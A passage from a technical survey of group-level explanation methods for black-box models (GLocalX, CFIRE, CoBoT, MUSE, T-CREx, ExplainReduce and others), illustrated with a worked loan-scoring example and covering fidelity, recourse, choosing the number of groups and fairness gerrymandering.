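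A feature's curve can also miss part of the effect of changing that feature. Moving the hour from 6 to 7, for example, can switch temperature and year to different curves. In a version with one split per feature, this switch added between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's curve did not show. CALM marks such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump.

In a study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour when using CALM's curves and 34% when using a curve and heatmaps. But everyone used CALM first, after a warm-up with its plots, so practice may account for some of the difference.

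When the authors retrained CALM on five overlapping parts of each dataset, 71% of the features had exactly the same tree every time. This figure includes features that were never split, which makes the trees look more stable than they would if those features were left out.

Correlated features are one reason trees can change. If status affects the slope of debt and income tends to differ by status, a split on income also makes the debt curves more alike, so CALM may split on either feature. According to the paper, REPID and similar methods have the same limitation, and both choices recover the structure of the interaction.

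That is true only while the correlation holds. Among the four applicants used earlier to test MAME's default graph, both employees earned 40 and the self-employed earned 20 and 30. Splitting at an income of 35 therefore separates the debt slopes of −1 and +1 perfectly, as splitting on status does. But under the income split, a self-employed applicant who earns 60 would receive the explanation for employees, which has the wrong sign for debt. To find out which feature the model uses, the bank can change status while keeping income fixed, then change income while keeping status fixed, and check which change reverses the effect of debt.

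## Describing groups by rules, by shared changes and in words

Regions still need curves or weights to show how the model behaves inside them. When the output is a decision, a single rule can both define the group and give the model's decision, as in "The model refuses employees with an income of at most 40, at most six years in the job and a debt of at least 15." An explanation can also describe a group by a shared change that would reverse the decision for its members, or in ordinary prose.

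### GLocalX: merging local rules

GLocalX builds a hierarchy upwards from single cases, as MAME does, but it merges rules instead of weights. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, take their local rules from LORE, a method that fits a small decision tree to altered copies of one case. GLocalX then works as follows:

1. Treat each local rule as a set of its own. Rank all pairs of sets by their overlap, which is the number of cases both cover divided by the number that either covers.
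2. Take the most similar pair. Join rules that lead to the same decision, and cut back rules that lead to different ones.
3. Keep the merged set if it does at least as well as the original pair on a measure that rewards fidelity and short rules. Otherwise, try the next pair.
4. Repeat until no merge helps, then discard all but the most faithful rules.

A join combines the ranges of each feature that both rules mention and drops any feature that only one of them mentions. For employees with six years in the job, the loan score is 42 + 0.5 × income − debt, so the first two rules below are always right:

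| Rule for these employees | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First local rule | At most 40 | At least 15 | Refuse |
| Second local rule | At most 30 | At least 10 | Refuse |
| Joined rule | At most 40 | At least 10 | Refuse |

The joined rule also covers employees with incomes between 30 and 40 and debts between 10 and 15, whom neither local rule covers. The model refuses most of them, but someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 52 and gets the loan. If applicants are spread evenly over these ranges, the joined rule is wrong for 8% of them.

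Dropping a condition can cause worse errors. If the second rule had no condition on employment status, the joined rule would also refuse self-employed applicants, whose debts raise their scores. Step 3 is meant to reject such merges.

The cut leaves the more faithful rule unchanged and narrows the other. In one of the paper's examples, the more faithful rule denies loans to unemployed people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000. The other rule accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, it covers only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000.

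This cut removes too much. Nobody is both unemployed and a manager, so the rules never conflicted. Even without the job conditions, they would conflict only over people who are at least 25 and ask for at least 10,000, so the weaker rule should still accept a 40-year-old who asks for 9,000. Removing the overlap from the weaker rule leaves an L-shaped area, which a single rule cannot describe, and the cut keeps only the corner of that area.

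Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with decision trees trained to copy the black box. The table shows fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets, for four of their eight comparisons. COMPAS is a dataset on reoffending.

| Dataset and model | GLocalX | Small tree | Full tree | All local rules, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, network | 91.2% (5) | 90.8% (28) | 91.7% (1,068) | 88.0% (6,838) |
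| COMPAS, network | 75.9% (3) | 78.0% (30) | 78.9% (1,014) | 62.7% (1,515) |
| COMPAS, forest | 87.0% (6) | 88.6% (30) | 90.6% (452) | 65.8% (1,515) |
| Tax fraud, forest | 85.4% (26) | 83.6% (28) | 85.3% (976) | 79.4% (2,013) |

GLocalX was more faithful than the small tree in four of the eight comparisons and less faithful in the other four. Its main advantage is therefore that it always used fewer rules, though they were usually longer. The unmerged rules did worse than GLocalX every time, because a rule that is right near one case can be wrong for other cases that meet its conditions.

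Readable rules also help people notice possible mistakes. One of the six rules for the COMPAS forest predicts that men under 45 with four or more prior offences will not reoffend. This looks backwards, and the two outcomes may have been swapped in print. Another table in the paper shows that people covered by the rules for reoffending had 9.9 prior offences on average, against 2.8 for the others. Three of the six rules are also special cases of another rule with the same outcome, so the merging left some repetition.

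### CFIRE and CoBoT: boxes around observed cases

A join can extend a rule to combinations that no local explanation covered. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) limits this by drawing the smallest possible boxes around observed cases. It works with any local explainer that indicates which features matter, and looks for sets of features that many explanations mark together. It keeps only closed sets, meaning no larger set occurs in all the same explanations. For example, if every explanation that marks debt also marks status, CFIRE discards "debt" and keeps "debt and status". For each set, it draws boxes around cases with the same decision, then selects a few boxes that together cover the cases.

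Equally accurate models can make the same prediction for different reasons, so a rule method that works on one model may fail on another. Müller and colleagues therefore tested CFIRE on 50 models for each of 14 datasets. They report that it found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models and was up to 100 times as fast as its strongest competitor.

GLocalX and CFIRE produce their rules once, from a fixed set of cases. CoBoT, introduced a year after CFIRE by largely the same team, revises its boxes as the black box makes new predictions. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) borrows a standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory has to fit everything observed but need not be true of what lies behind the observations. CoBoT's boxes must likewise match the black box on every recorded case.

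For each new case, CoBoT runs LIME and selects up to three features that most support the prediction. Cases with the same selected features share a set of boxes. Suppose instead that CoBoT may use only one feature, and that LIME selects debt for all of these employees with six years in the job:

| New applicant | Decision | CoBoT's response |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 5 | Lend | Create a box at 5 |
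| Income 40, debt 9 | Lend | Stretch the box to cover 5 to 9 |
| Income 40, debt 20 | Refuse | Create a second box at 20 |
| Income 30, debt 8 | Refuse | Dissolve the first box and create separate boxes at 5, 8 and 9 |
| Income 40, debt 8 | Lend | Allow a second feature and rebuild all the boxes |

The last step is necessary because two applicants now have the same debt but different decisions, so no set of boxes based on debt alone can match both decisions.

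Müller and colleagues tried CoBoT on one neural network, which sorts abalone, a type of shellfish, into three age classes. After 4,177 cases, CoBoT had 20 boxes for 16 sets of features. Only 187 cases (4.5%) required an update. Since every case was new to the boxes when it arrived, the 95.5% that needed no update serve as a rough test on unseen data.

That test is easier than it looks, because LIME explains the class that the black box has already predicted, and the features it selects determine which boxes apply. With 20 boxes for 16 sets of features, at least 12 sets have only one box, so the selected features alone determine the class for those sets. Applying the boxes to a new case also requires running LIME, which needs the black box's prediction, so the boxes cannot replace the black box.

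### MUSE and REASONX: groups that the user chooses

GLocalX, CFIRE and CoBoT all find the groups automatically. A doctor may instead want to know how a model makes predictions for particular patients, such as smokers who do not exercise. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method designed for such questions. The outer level of its rules defines the groups, and the inner level gives the conditions under which the model makes each prediction within a group. The user can name the features for the outer level or let the algorithm choose them.

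MUSE selects its rules from a long list of candidate conditions, using a weighted sum of five goals:

- Disagree with the black box as little as possible.
- Cover as many cases as possible.
- Avoid rules that overlap.
- Use few conditions.
- Keep the features that define the groups out of the inner rules.

Finding the best selection would take too long, so MUSE uses a search that is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible total score. This guarantee means little in practice because an empty explanation has no errors, overlaps or conditions, and so gets the maximum score on every goal except coverage.

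Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people could use the rules. Thirty-three participants each saw one of three explanations of a neural network that predicts depression and answered five questions about what the model would predict for certain patients. Another 11 people answered the same questions using versions of MUSE whose outer level matched the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
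|---|---|---|
| MUSE, matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE, standard | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Unordered rules (IDS) | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Ordered rules (BDL) | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

If the 33 participants were divided evenly, each group gave 55 answers, so standard MUSE led the unordered rules by about three answers. The differences in speed are more convincing. The researchers checked answers against the explanation rather than the black box, so the study shows that people can read the rules but doesn't show that the rules match the black box's behavior.

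Even rules with high fidelity can mislead. *How do I fool you?* (2019) extends MUSE to produce deliberately misleading explanations. When features are correlated, rules can match the black box's predictions perfectly while using entirely different features. A lender could therefore publish rules that match its model's predictions but leave out the features people would object to.

Another criticism is that MUSE can use different features in each group, which makes the groups hard to compare. *Incremental XAI* (2024) proposes explaining the largest group first and describing the others by how they differ from it. The loan model suits this format because only the effect of debt differs between its two groups.

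REASONX lets the user define groups more freely, because its constraints can combine several features. For employees with six years in the job, the loan model lends when debt is at most half of income minus 8. One linear constraint expresses this exactly, whereas boxes can only approximate the slanted border with steps. The user can also add background knowledge, such as the fact that years in the job cannot decrease, and ask for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The user can then include the answer in the next query.

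REASONX derives all these answers from a decision tree. If the tree approximates a black box, the answers are correct for the tree but may be wrong for the black box. State and colleagues therefore call REASONX model-agnostic only if the tree is sufficiently faithful to the black box. Fidelity can be estimated separately for each leaf, so a user can check whether an answer depends on a part of the tree that approximates the black box poorly.

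### One change for many people

A group counterfactual is a single change that would alter the decision for many people. Take four applicants whom the bank has refused:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Score | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 40 | 6 | 20 | 42 | Debt −8 |
| Employee 2 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 44 | Debt −6 |
| Self-employed 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 46 | Income +8 |
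| Self-employed 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 44 | Income +12 |

The cost of a change is the extra income or repaid debt in thousands of dollars. (The model would also accept the self-employed applicants if they borrowed more, but a bank would hardly recommend that, so the table leaves it out.) The bank can give everyone the same advice or divide them into groups:

| Advice | Different changes | People helped | Average cost to those helped |
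|---|---|---|---|
| Debt −8 for everyone | 1 | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| Income +12 for everyone | 1 | 3 of 4 | 12 |
| Income +16 for everyone | 1 | 4 of 4 | 16 |
| Debt −8 for employees, income +12 for the self-employed | 2 | 4 of 4 | 10 |
| The cheapest change for each person | 4 | 4 of 4 | 8.5 |

A single change can help everyone only if it is large enough for the person furthest from approval. Adding a second change lowers the average cost from 16 to 10, but using four changes lowers it only to 8.5.

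Some methods give people in a group the same direction of change but let the amount vary, so the advice has to include a separate figure for each person. Two directions, "less debt" for employees and "more income" for the self-employed, are enough to reach the minimum cost of 8.5. If "more income" is the only direction, the average cost is 12.

### T-CREx: a target region for each group

T-CREx gives each group a target region instead of a fixed change. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, train decision trees to copy the black box and search them for large boxes in which nearly all cases get the desired decision. Each refused applicant is then matched with the box that has the lowest cost:

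$$\text{cost}=\text{number of features to change}-\text{share of all cases in the box}$$

The second term favours common situations, which applicants are more likely to be able to reach. Because it cannot exceed 1, it only breaks ties between boxes that require the same number of changes.

Suppose two boxes describe employees with six years in the job. Box 1 requires income of at least 40 and debt of at most 10, and contains 30% of cases. Box 2 requires income of at least 60 and debt of at most 20, and contains 15%. Everyone in either box scores at least 52.

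| Refused employee | Cost of box 1 | Cost of box 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 20 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 | Box 1: reduce debt to 10 |
| Income 30, debt 15 | 2 − 0.30 = 1.70 | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 | Box 2: raise income to 60 |

The second employee gets poor advice. Doubling an income of 30 is much harder than earning 10 more and repaying 5 of debt, which would be enough to reach box 1. T-CREx recommends the harder change because its cost function counts how many features change, not by how much.

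T-CREx also describes who should receive each piece of advice. It divides the inputs into cells along the edges of the boxes, finds the box that takes the least change to reach from each cell, and merges neighbouring cells that are assigned the same box. Bewley and colleagues call the resulting conditions metarules. In the example, one metarule assigns employees with an income of at least 40 and a debt above 10 to box 1. A new applicant can check these conditions to find the right advice.

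The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of features. Four boxes and ten features could produce 9¹⁰ cells, or about 3.5 billion. Boxes often share edges, which reduces the number. Bewley and colleagues still found T-CREx orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods that express counterfactuals as rules.

### Finding the groups and changes together

Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, use one formula for local, group and global counterfactuals:

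$$x_n'=x_n+k_n\,d_{g(n)}$$

Here *x*ₙ is person *n*, *d* is the direction shared by that person's group *g*(*n*), and *k*ₙ is how far the person has to move. The explanation is global if the whole dataset is one group, and local if each person has a separate direction.

The method starts with as many directions as people. It then adjusts the directions, distances and group memberships together so that the decisions change, the moves are short and the results resemble real cases. These adjustments rely on the model's gradients, so the method is not model-agnostic. It also only lists each group's members and doesn't give conditions that describe them, as T-CREx does.

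A penalty keeps the number of groups down:

$$\ell_k=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

where *K* is the number of available directions and *p*ₖ is the share of people who use direction *k*. The penalty is zero if everyone uses the same direction and 1 if all directions are used equally. It depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their number. Two equal groups give a sum of 0.69 before the division by log *K*, but three groups with 90%, 5% and 5% of the people give only 0.39. The penalty can therefore favour one large group and several tiny ones over two equal groups.

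Furman and colleagues compared their method with T-CREx and with EA and GLANCE, which find groups and changes in separate steps. The black box was a small neural network. These are the results for the HELOC credit data:

| Method | Groups | Decisions changed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA | 4.6 | 100% | 1.90 |
| GLANCE | 10 | 95% | 1.00 |
| Furman and colleagues | 17 | 100% | 0.48 |
| T-CREx | 27 | 94% | 0.07 |

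The distances fall as the number of groups rises, just as the costs did for the four applicants. The table therefore doesn't show which method would be best with, say, ten groups.

The method of Furman and colleagues changed every decision on all six datasets and used fewer groups than T-CREx on five. But on the five datasets other than the images of digits, T-CREx's changes were less than a third as large as those of their method, so their claim that it consistently outperformed the alternatives does not hold for the size of the changes. T-CREx was less reliable on some of these five datasets, and changed only 79% of decisions on the Law dataset.

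In a separate case study, Furman and colleagues allowed changes to only five of the HELOC features and restricted their directions. For example, the share of available credit in use could only fall. The method found six groups of rejected applicants. Some mainly needed more accounts in good standing, while others needed to reduce their revolving credit. A lender could write an advice sheet for each group, but would still have to work out which one suits a new applicant.

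### Comparing recourse between groups

Recourse is a person's ability to change an unfavourable decision, and comparing it between groups can reveal unequal treatment. Among the four refused applicants, the smallest changes needed for approval averaged 7 for the employees and 10 for the self-employed. In a real audit, the groups would usually differ in a protected characteristic such as gender or race.

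In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) adapt two measures from FACTS, a method for auditing models. Equal effectiveness means that similar shares of each group can obtain a favourable decision. Equal choice means that each group has a similar number of changes that lead to such a decision.

These measures can give conflicting results. If changes are limited to a cost of 8, both employees can get the loan but only one of the self-employed can, so effectiveness is unequal. But each group has two pieces of advice in the earlier table that work for all its members (debt −8 and income +16 for employees, income +12 and income +16 for the self-employed), so the groups have equal choice.

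Ezzeddine and colleagues go beyond auditing and train a system to offer comparable changes to different groups. This may be fairer to the people who receive the advice, but it would make the explanations less useful to an auditor. If the system told employees to make changes costing 10 as well, the gap between the groups would disappear from the explanations even though the model had not changed. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite research showing that counterfactuals can hide a model's unfairness. An auditor should therefore compare the cheapest changes that work for each group and ask whether there is a legitimate reason for any gap.

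### Descriptions in words

Rules are easy to turn into sentences. Bewley and colleagues use a template that separates the features a person has to change from those that must stay within a range, so the same box can produce different advice for different groups. For an employee with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, box 1 becomes "Reduce your debt to 10 or less while keeping your income at 40 or more." For one with an income of 30 and a debt of 8, it becomes "Raise your income to 40 or more while keeping your debt at 10 or less." Both sentences keep the exact thresholds, so they are as faithful as the rule.

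Freer wording is easier to read but can lose this precision. Among employees with an income of 40 and six years in the job, the loan model refuses those with debts above 12. A summary might read "The model refuses employees who are heavily in debt." If debts are spread evenly between 0 and 20, a reader who takes "heavily" to mean above 16 will mispredict the decision for a fifth of these employees. Another reader might choose 12 and make no mistakes, so the fidelity of the description depends on who reads it.

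Groups of texts or images often can't be described by thresholds on features, so a description in words may be the most practical choice. A person or a language model can write one after looking at some of the group's members. But a description can sound right and still be wrong about the model, as in the study of image classifiers where groups that looked coherent did not predict where the classifier did badly.

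Testing a group's description in words takes two steps. First, people who have not seen the group use the description to pick out matching cases from new data. If they disagree about which cases match, the wording is too vague. Next, the black box makes predictions for the cases they picked. If the description is "complaints about late deliveries, which the model marks as urgent", its fidelity is the share of the picked complaints that the model marks as urgent. That share needs a comparison with other complaints, because the description would get a perfect score if the model marked everything as urgent.

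## Choosing the number of groups and placing new cases

Every form of group-level explanation requires deciding how many groups to use and how to assign each new case to a group. Both decisions can change the explanation a person receives, even though the black box stays the same.

### More groups always reduce the spread

Suppose six applicants each have a local explanation consisting of one number, the points that an extra thousand of debt adds to the score. The six numbers are −5, −4, −3, 3, 4 and 5. Their average is zero, so the total spread, the sum of the squared distances from the average, is 25 + 16 + 9 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 100.

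Now put the negative numbers in one group and the positive numbers in another. The group averages are −4 and 4. Within each group, the squared distances from the group's average are 1, 0 and 1, so the spread within groups is 4. Each group average is 4 away from the overall average, and counting this distance once per applicant gives a spread between groups of 6 × 4² = 96. The two parts add up to the original 100, as they do for any grouping:

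$$\sum_i(\omega_i-\bar\omega)^2=\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(\omega_i-\bar\omega_g)^2+\sum_g n_g(\bar\omega_g-\bar\omega)^2$$

Here ω*ᵢ* is the explanation of case *i*, ω̄ is the overall average, and ω̄₍g₎ is the average of group *g*, which has *n*₍g₎ members. The formula follows from writing each case's difference from the overall average as its difference from the group average plus the difference between the two averages. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which adds up to zero over each group because the members' differences from the group average cancel out. If the explanations contain several numbers, the formula holds for each number and therefore also for the squared differences added across all of them. It does not hold for medians, which Two Step reports.

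The table gives the best grouping of each size. For comparison, it includes six evenly spaced numbers (−5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5), which have no natural groups.

| Groups | Within groups | Between groups | Within groups, evenly spaced | Between groups, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 96 | 16 | 54 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 6 | 64 |

For the original numbers, adding a second group reduces the spread within groups by 96 points, and adding a third reduces it by only 1.5. With six groups, the spread is zero because each number is its own group. We therefore can't choose the number of groups by minimizing the spread.

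An "elbow" in the plot of spread against the number of groups, where the curve stops falling steeply, is a common but unreliable guide to how many groups to use. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows that these plots look much the same for three clear clusters as for data with no clusters. The first split of the evenly spaced numbers removes 77% of the spread, even though they have no clusters.

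Schubert recommends older alternatives, such as the variance ratio criterion. For *n* cases in *k* groups it is

$$\frac{\text{spread between groups}/(k-1)}{\text{spread within groups}/(n-k)}$$

For the original numbers, this gives 96 with two groups and 58.5 with three, so it selects two. For the evenly spaced numbers, it gives 13.5 and 16, so it selects three groups where none exist, and only the low scores indicate the problem. It can never select a single group, because *k* − 1 would be zero.

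Schubert also suggests dividing the spread within groups by *n* − *k* and taking the square root, because the result is in the same units as the explanations. For the original numbers, this gives 4.5 points for one group, 1.0 for two and 0.9 for three. A loan officer can judge whether an error of about one point matters.

### ExplainReduce: a few local models for most cases

The spread within a group measures how much its explanations differ from one another. *Regional Explanations* recommends a version of this measure to check cluster quality, but the spread would also be small if all the explanations in a group were wrong in the same way. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) instead choose explanations by how well they predict the black box's output.

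ExplainReduce is based on the observation that a local explanation often works almost as well for neighbouring cases as for its own. It therefore starts with several hundred local explanations and keeps a few of them, called proxies. Any explanation that can make predictions will do, including LIME's linear models and LORE's rules. The method calculates the error of every explanation on every case and assigns each case to the proxy with the smallest error on it.

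A proxy covers a case if its error there is at most ε, a tolerance that the user sets. The coverage of a set of proxies *S* is the share of cases that at least one of them covers:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\Bigl\{j:\ \min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\bigr)\le\varepsilon\Bigr\}\Bigr|$$

where *g*ᵢ is explanation *i* and ℓ measures the error.

Suppose the loan model scores three employees with debts of 20, 16 and 10 and three self-employed applicants with debts of 12, 5 and 4. If their local explanations are exact, an employee's explanation predicts every employee's score perfectly but is off by twice the debt for a self-employed applicant.

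| Proxies | Covered with a tolerance of 10 points | Covered with a tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One employee's explanation | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| One self-employed applicant's explanation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| One of each | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With a tolerance of 10, someone satisfied with 80% coverage would stop after the first proxy. That proxy covers the self-employed applicants who owe 5 and 4, although it gives debt the wrong sign for both. This is possible because coverage is based on an explanation's predictions, which can be nearly right even when a weight is very wrong.

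ExplainReduce can maximise coverage, minimise the average error, or balance the two by maximising

$$U(S)=\lambda\,C(S,\varepsilon)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{L_0-L(S)}{L_0}$$

Here *L*(*S*) is the average error when every case uses its best proxy, *L*₀ is the error of a simple starting point such as a single model, and λ sets the balance. Seppäläinen and colleagues use λ = 0.5.

Like SP-LIME, the algorithm at each step adds the proxy that improves the objective most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value. For the average error, the guarantee applies to the improvement over the starting point. The algorithm usually does better than this: in a test with 100 LIME explanations and five proxies on four datasets, it reached 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage. When it minimised the error, the result was 1.25 to 2.1 times the lowest possible on the training cases, but at most 1.2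 times on new cases.

### How many proxies were enough

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve datasets, half with numerical outcomes and half with classes. The black boxes included neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. On most datasets, about five proxies matched the black box on new cases as well as the full set of 500 local explanations did, and sometimes better. Using more than five helped little. A random sample of the local explanations was enough to find good proxies, so users don't have to explain every case first.

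Five explanations can outperform the 500 they came from, probably because an explanation fitted around one case also picks up quirks of that case, whereas a proxy has to work for many.

One of the datasets contained 266,421 simulated particle jets from proton collisions, and the black box predicted whether a quark or a gluon had produced each jet. ExplainReduce cut 500 explanations to four, which agreed with physical theory, for instance that wider jets are more likely to come from gluons. The four also resembled the averages of five clusters that the team had found in an earlier study.

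The balanced version of ExplainReduce generally matched or beat SP-LIME, GLocalX and a method based on integer programming, though GLocalX was slightly better on one dataset. On one task, ExplainReduce and SP-LIME took seconds, while GLocalX and the integer programming method took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

"Five is enough" means that five proxies are about as good as the full set of local explanations, which may be poor. On the Adult income data, a single global linear model had a lower average error on new cases than the full set of local explanations. But it gave an acceptable explanation for only about 60% of cases, fewer than the proxies did. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a reader cares more about the average error or about how many people get an acceptable explanation.

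Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores where in the data each proxy applies. The cases assigned to one proxy may therefore be scattered across the data and have no short description.

### The heterogeneity index and the number of regions

Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, propose an index of how much the importance of a model's inputs changes from one region to another. In each region they calculate every input's share of the variation in the output, and split the joint effect of two inputs equally between them. After scaling the shares in each region to add up to 1, they average the differences over all pairs of regions:

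$$H=\frac{1}{\binom{q}{2}}\sum_{r<s}\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\bigl|\tilde S_{i,r}-\tilde S_{i,s}\bigr|$$

where *q* is the number of regions and *S̃*₍i,r₎ is the share of input *i* in region *r*. If two inputs have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in one region and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, *H* is 0.6, because 60% of the importance has moved. If all regions have the same shares, *H* is zero.

The default is to sort the cases by the output or by one input and cut the list into regions of equal size. Kozlova and colleagues varied the number of regions from 2 to 15 for nine test functions. The index often jumped between two and three regions and usually changed more smoothly from four onwards. It then often fell slowly as the regions shrank.

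One function had a higher index with odd numbers of regions than with even ones because it behaved differently in the middle of its output range. An odd number of regions gives the middle its own region, while an even number splits it in half and groups each half with other cases.

A simple example reproduces the pattern. Suppose only debt matters in the middle fifth of the cases, only income matters elsewhere, and the shares in a mixed region are a weighted average of the debt-only and income-only shares.

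| Regions | Debt's share in each region | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.32 |

An analyst who tried only two regions would conclude that the model behaves the same way everywhere. Kozlova and colleagues suggest starting with five regions and trying several other numbers if the model is a black box. They also suggest starting with about 10,000 cases, because 100 cases would put only 20 in each of the five regions.

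Equal-sized regions can miss rare behaviour at any of these sizes. In a model of river flooding, floods occurred in about 0.03% of the simulations. With five equal regions, the index for the overflow level was only 0.23. Comparing floods with all other simulations raised it to about two-thirds. Dyke height mattered most overall, but riverbed roughness mattered more once a flood had begun.

The index also ignores the direction of an effect, so a low index is weak evidence that one explanation fits everyone. In a model of the carbon footprint of wooden pallets, reusing a pallet more often lowers emissions if the pallet ends up in landfill and raises them if it is burned, yet the index for a split between landfill and burning was only 0.03. For the loan model, a split between employees and the self-employed would give an index of zero, because debt accounts for the same share of the variation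 in both groups.

### Choosing a level

The simplest choice is a fixed number of groups, small enough for people to read, such as the four in the MAME user study. This keeps the explanation short, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the model. For example, when Herbinger and colleagues used only two regions on the bicycle data, 30% of the disagreement between methods remained.

An expert can choose the number of groups instead, as in the pump study. Experts can act on groups they recognise, but they may overlook a pattern they did not expect.

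The analyst can choose the number of groups by adding a fixed penalty for each group to the spread within groups and picking the number with the lowest total. For the first set of six numbers, any penalty between 1.5 and 96 gives two groups. For the evenly spaced numbers, a penalty between 10 and 54 gives two groups and one between 2 and 10 gives three. The analyst still has to use judgement, but it is a good sign when a wide range of penalties gives the same answer.

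Some penalties on the number of groups come from statistical theory, so the user doesn't have to set their size, but they can still give the wrong number. Schubert tested one version of the Bayesian information criterion on artificial data with 25 clusters. It gave 25 clusters when up to 50 were allowed, but 100 when up to 100 were allowed. A corrected version gave 25 both times.

A fidelity threshold fits the purpose of an explanation best. The user might ask for the fewest groups needed to predict the score within three points for 90% of new cases. This criterion is easy to understand and check, but meeting it may take more groups than users want to read. It also doesn't limit the error for the remaining 10% of cases, which may have something in common.

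However they choose the number of groups, analysts should repeat the analysis with a few more and a few fewer, and report which findings hold. A finding that appears only with five groups may only reflect where the group boundaries fell. For example, R-LOCO's results on its linear test barely changed between 2 and 20 clusters, so they didn't depend much on this choice.

### Placing a new case

Like MAME and Two Step, ExplainReduce gives a new case the explanation of the nearest training case. This works with any grouping, but the result depends on how the user measures distance.

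Suppose that the training data contain only two loan applicants, both with five years in the job and a debt of 10. One is an employee with an income of 40, and the other is self-employed with an income of 30. Measure income in thousands of dollars and count a difference in status as 1. A new applicant is an employee with the same debt and years in the job:

| New employee's income | Distance to the employee | Distance to the self-employed applicant | Debt weight received | Actual score |
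|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9 | 5.10 | 5.00 | +1 | 47.45 |
| 35.0 | 5.00 | 5.10 | −1 | 47.50 |

An extra $100 of income raises the score by 0.05 points but reverses the explanation. At the lower income, the applicant would learn that more debt helps, which is false for an employee. If a difference in status counted as 20 instead of 1, the applicant would get the correct weight at either income.

Membership by rule avoids this error if the rule uses the right feature. "Employee" gives a debt weight of −1 at any income.

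But rules also have sharp borders. In the earlier example *f* = *X*₁², the two groups lie on either side of zero, and their best straight lines have slopes of −1 and +1. Moving *x*₁ from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore switches the explanation's slope from one to the other, even though the model's output is the same at both points and its true slope is close to zero. The rule puts both cases in the right group, but the group's explanation is poor near the border.

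Seppäläinen and colleagues measure instability by applying each case's explanation to that case's five nearest neighbours and averaging the errors. This measure can miss a reversal, because two explanations with opposite weights may both predict well for applicants with little debt.

R-LOCO labels a case "undecidable" if it is equally close to two clusters. Exact ties are rare when features are continuous, so a margin would be more useful. If a case is almost as close to a second cluster as to its nearest, the user could see both clusters' explanations and a warning that they differ.

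The black box has already scored the person who asks for an explanation, so that score can also be used to check the choice of group. For the employee with an income of 34.9, the employees' explanation predicts 47.45 and the self-employed one predicts 67.45. Only the first matches the actual score. One match could be a coincidence, so it is safer to compare the explanations on several altered copies of the applicant as well. If no group's explanation predicts the score well, the case may be an outlier that needs its own local explanation.

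### How a grouping can hide a badly treated subgroup

Since the choice of groups affects what people see, a company could choose groups that make its model look fair. Suppose the bank reports the effect of debt separately for low, middle and high incomes. Half of the applicants in each band are self-employed, so the average debt weight is zero in all three. The bank could then truthfully state that debt has no average effect in any income band, even though an employee who owes 20 scores 40 points less than an otherwise identical self-employed applicant.

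Calculating the spread shows that this grouping explains none of the variation in the effect of debt. All three bands have the same average debt weight, so the spread between groups is zero and the spread within groups is as large as the spread across the whole dataset. An auditor should therefore ask for the spread within each group as well as the averages.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a similar example for decisions. A population is evenly divided by race and gender, and a model approves only black men and white women:

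| Share approved | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reports by race alone or by gender alone show equal treatment, but a report that combines the two shows that the model rejects every black woman and every white man.

The number of combinations to check grows quickly. With 18 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 262,144 combinations that specify all of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching a rich set of subgroups for unfairness is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no algorithm solves quickly in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms can still search well in practice.

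They also warn against allowing every possible subgroup. Any imperfect model is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassified, but nobody could describe that group in advance or use it to predict further errors. An audit should use subgroups whose definitions also apply to new people.

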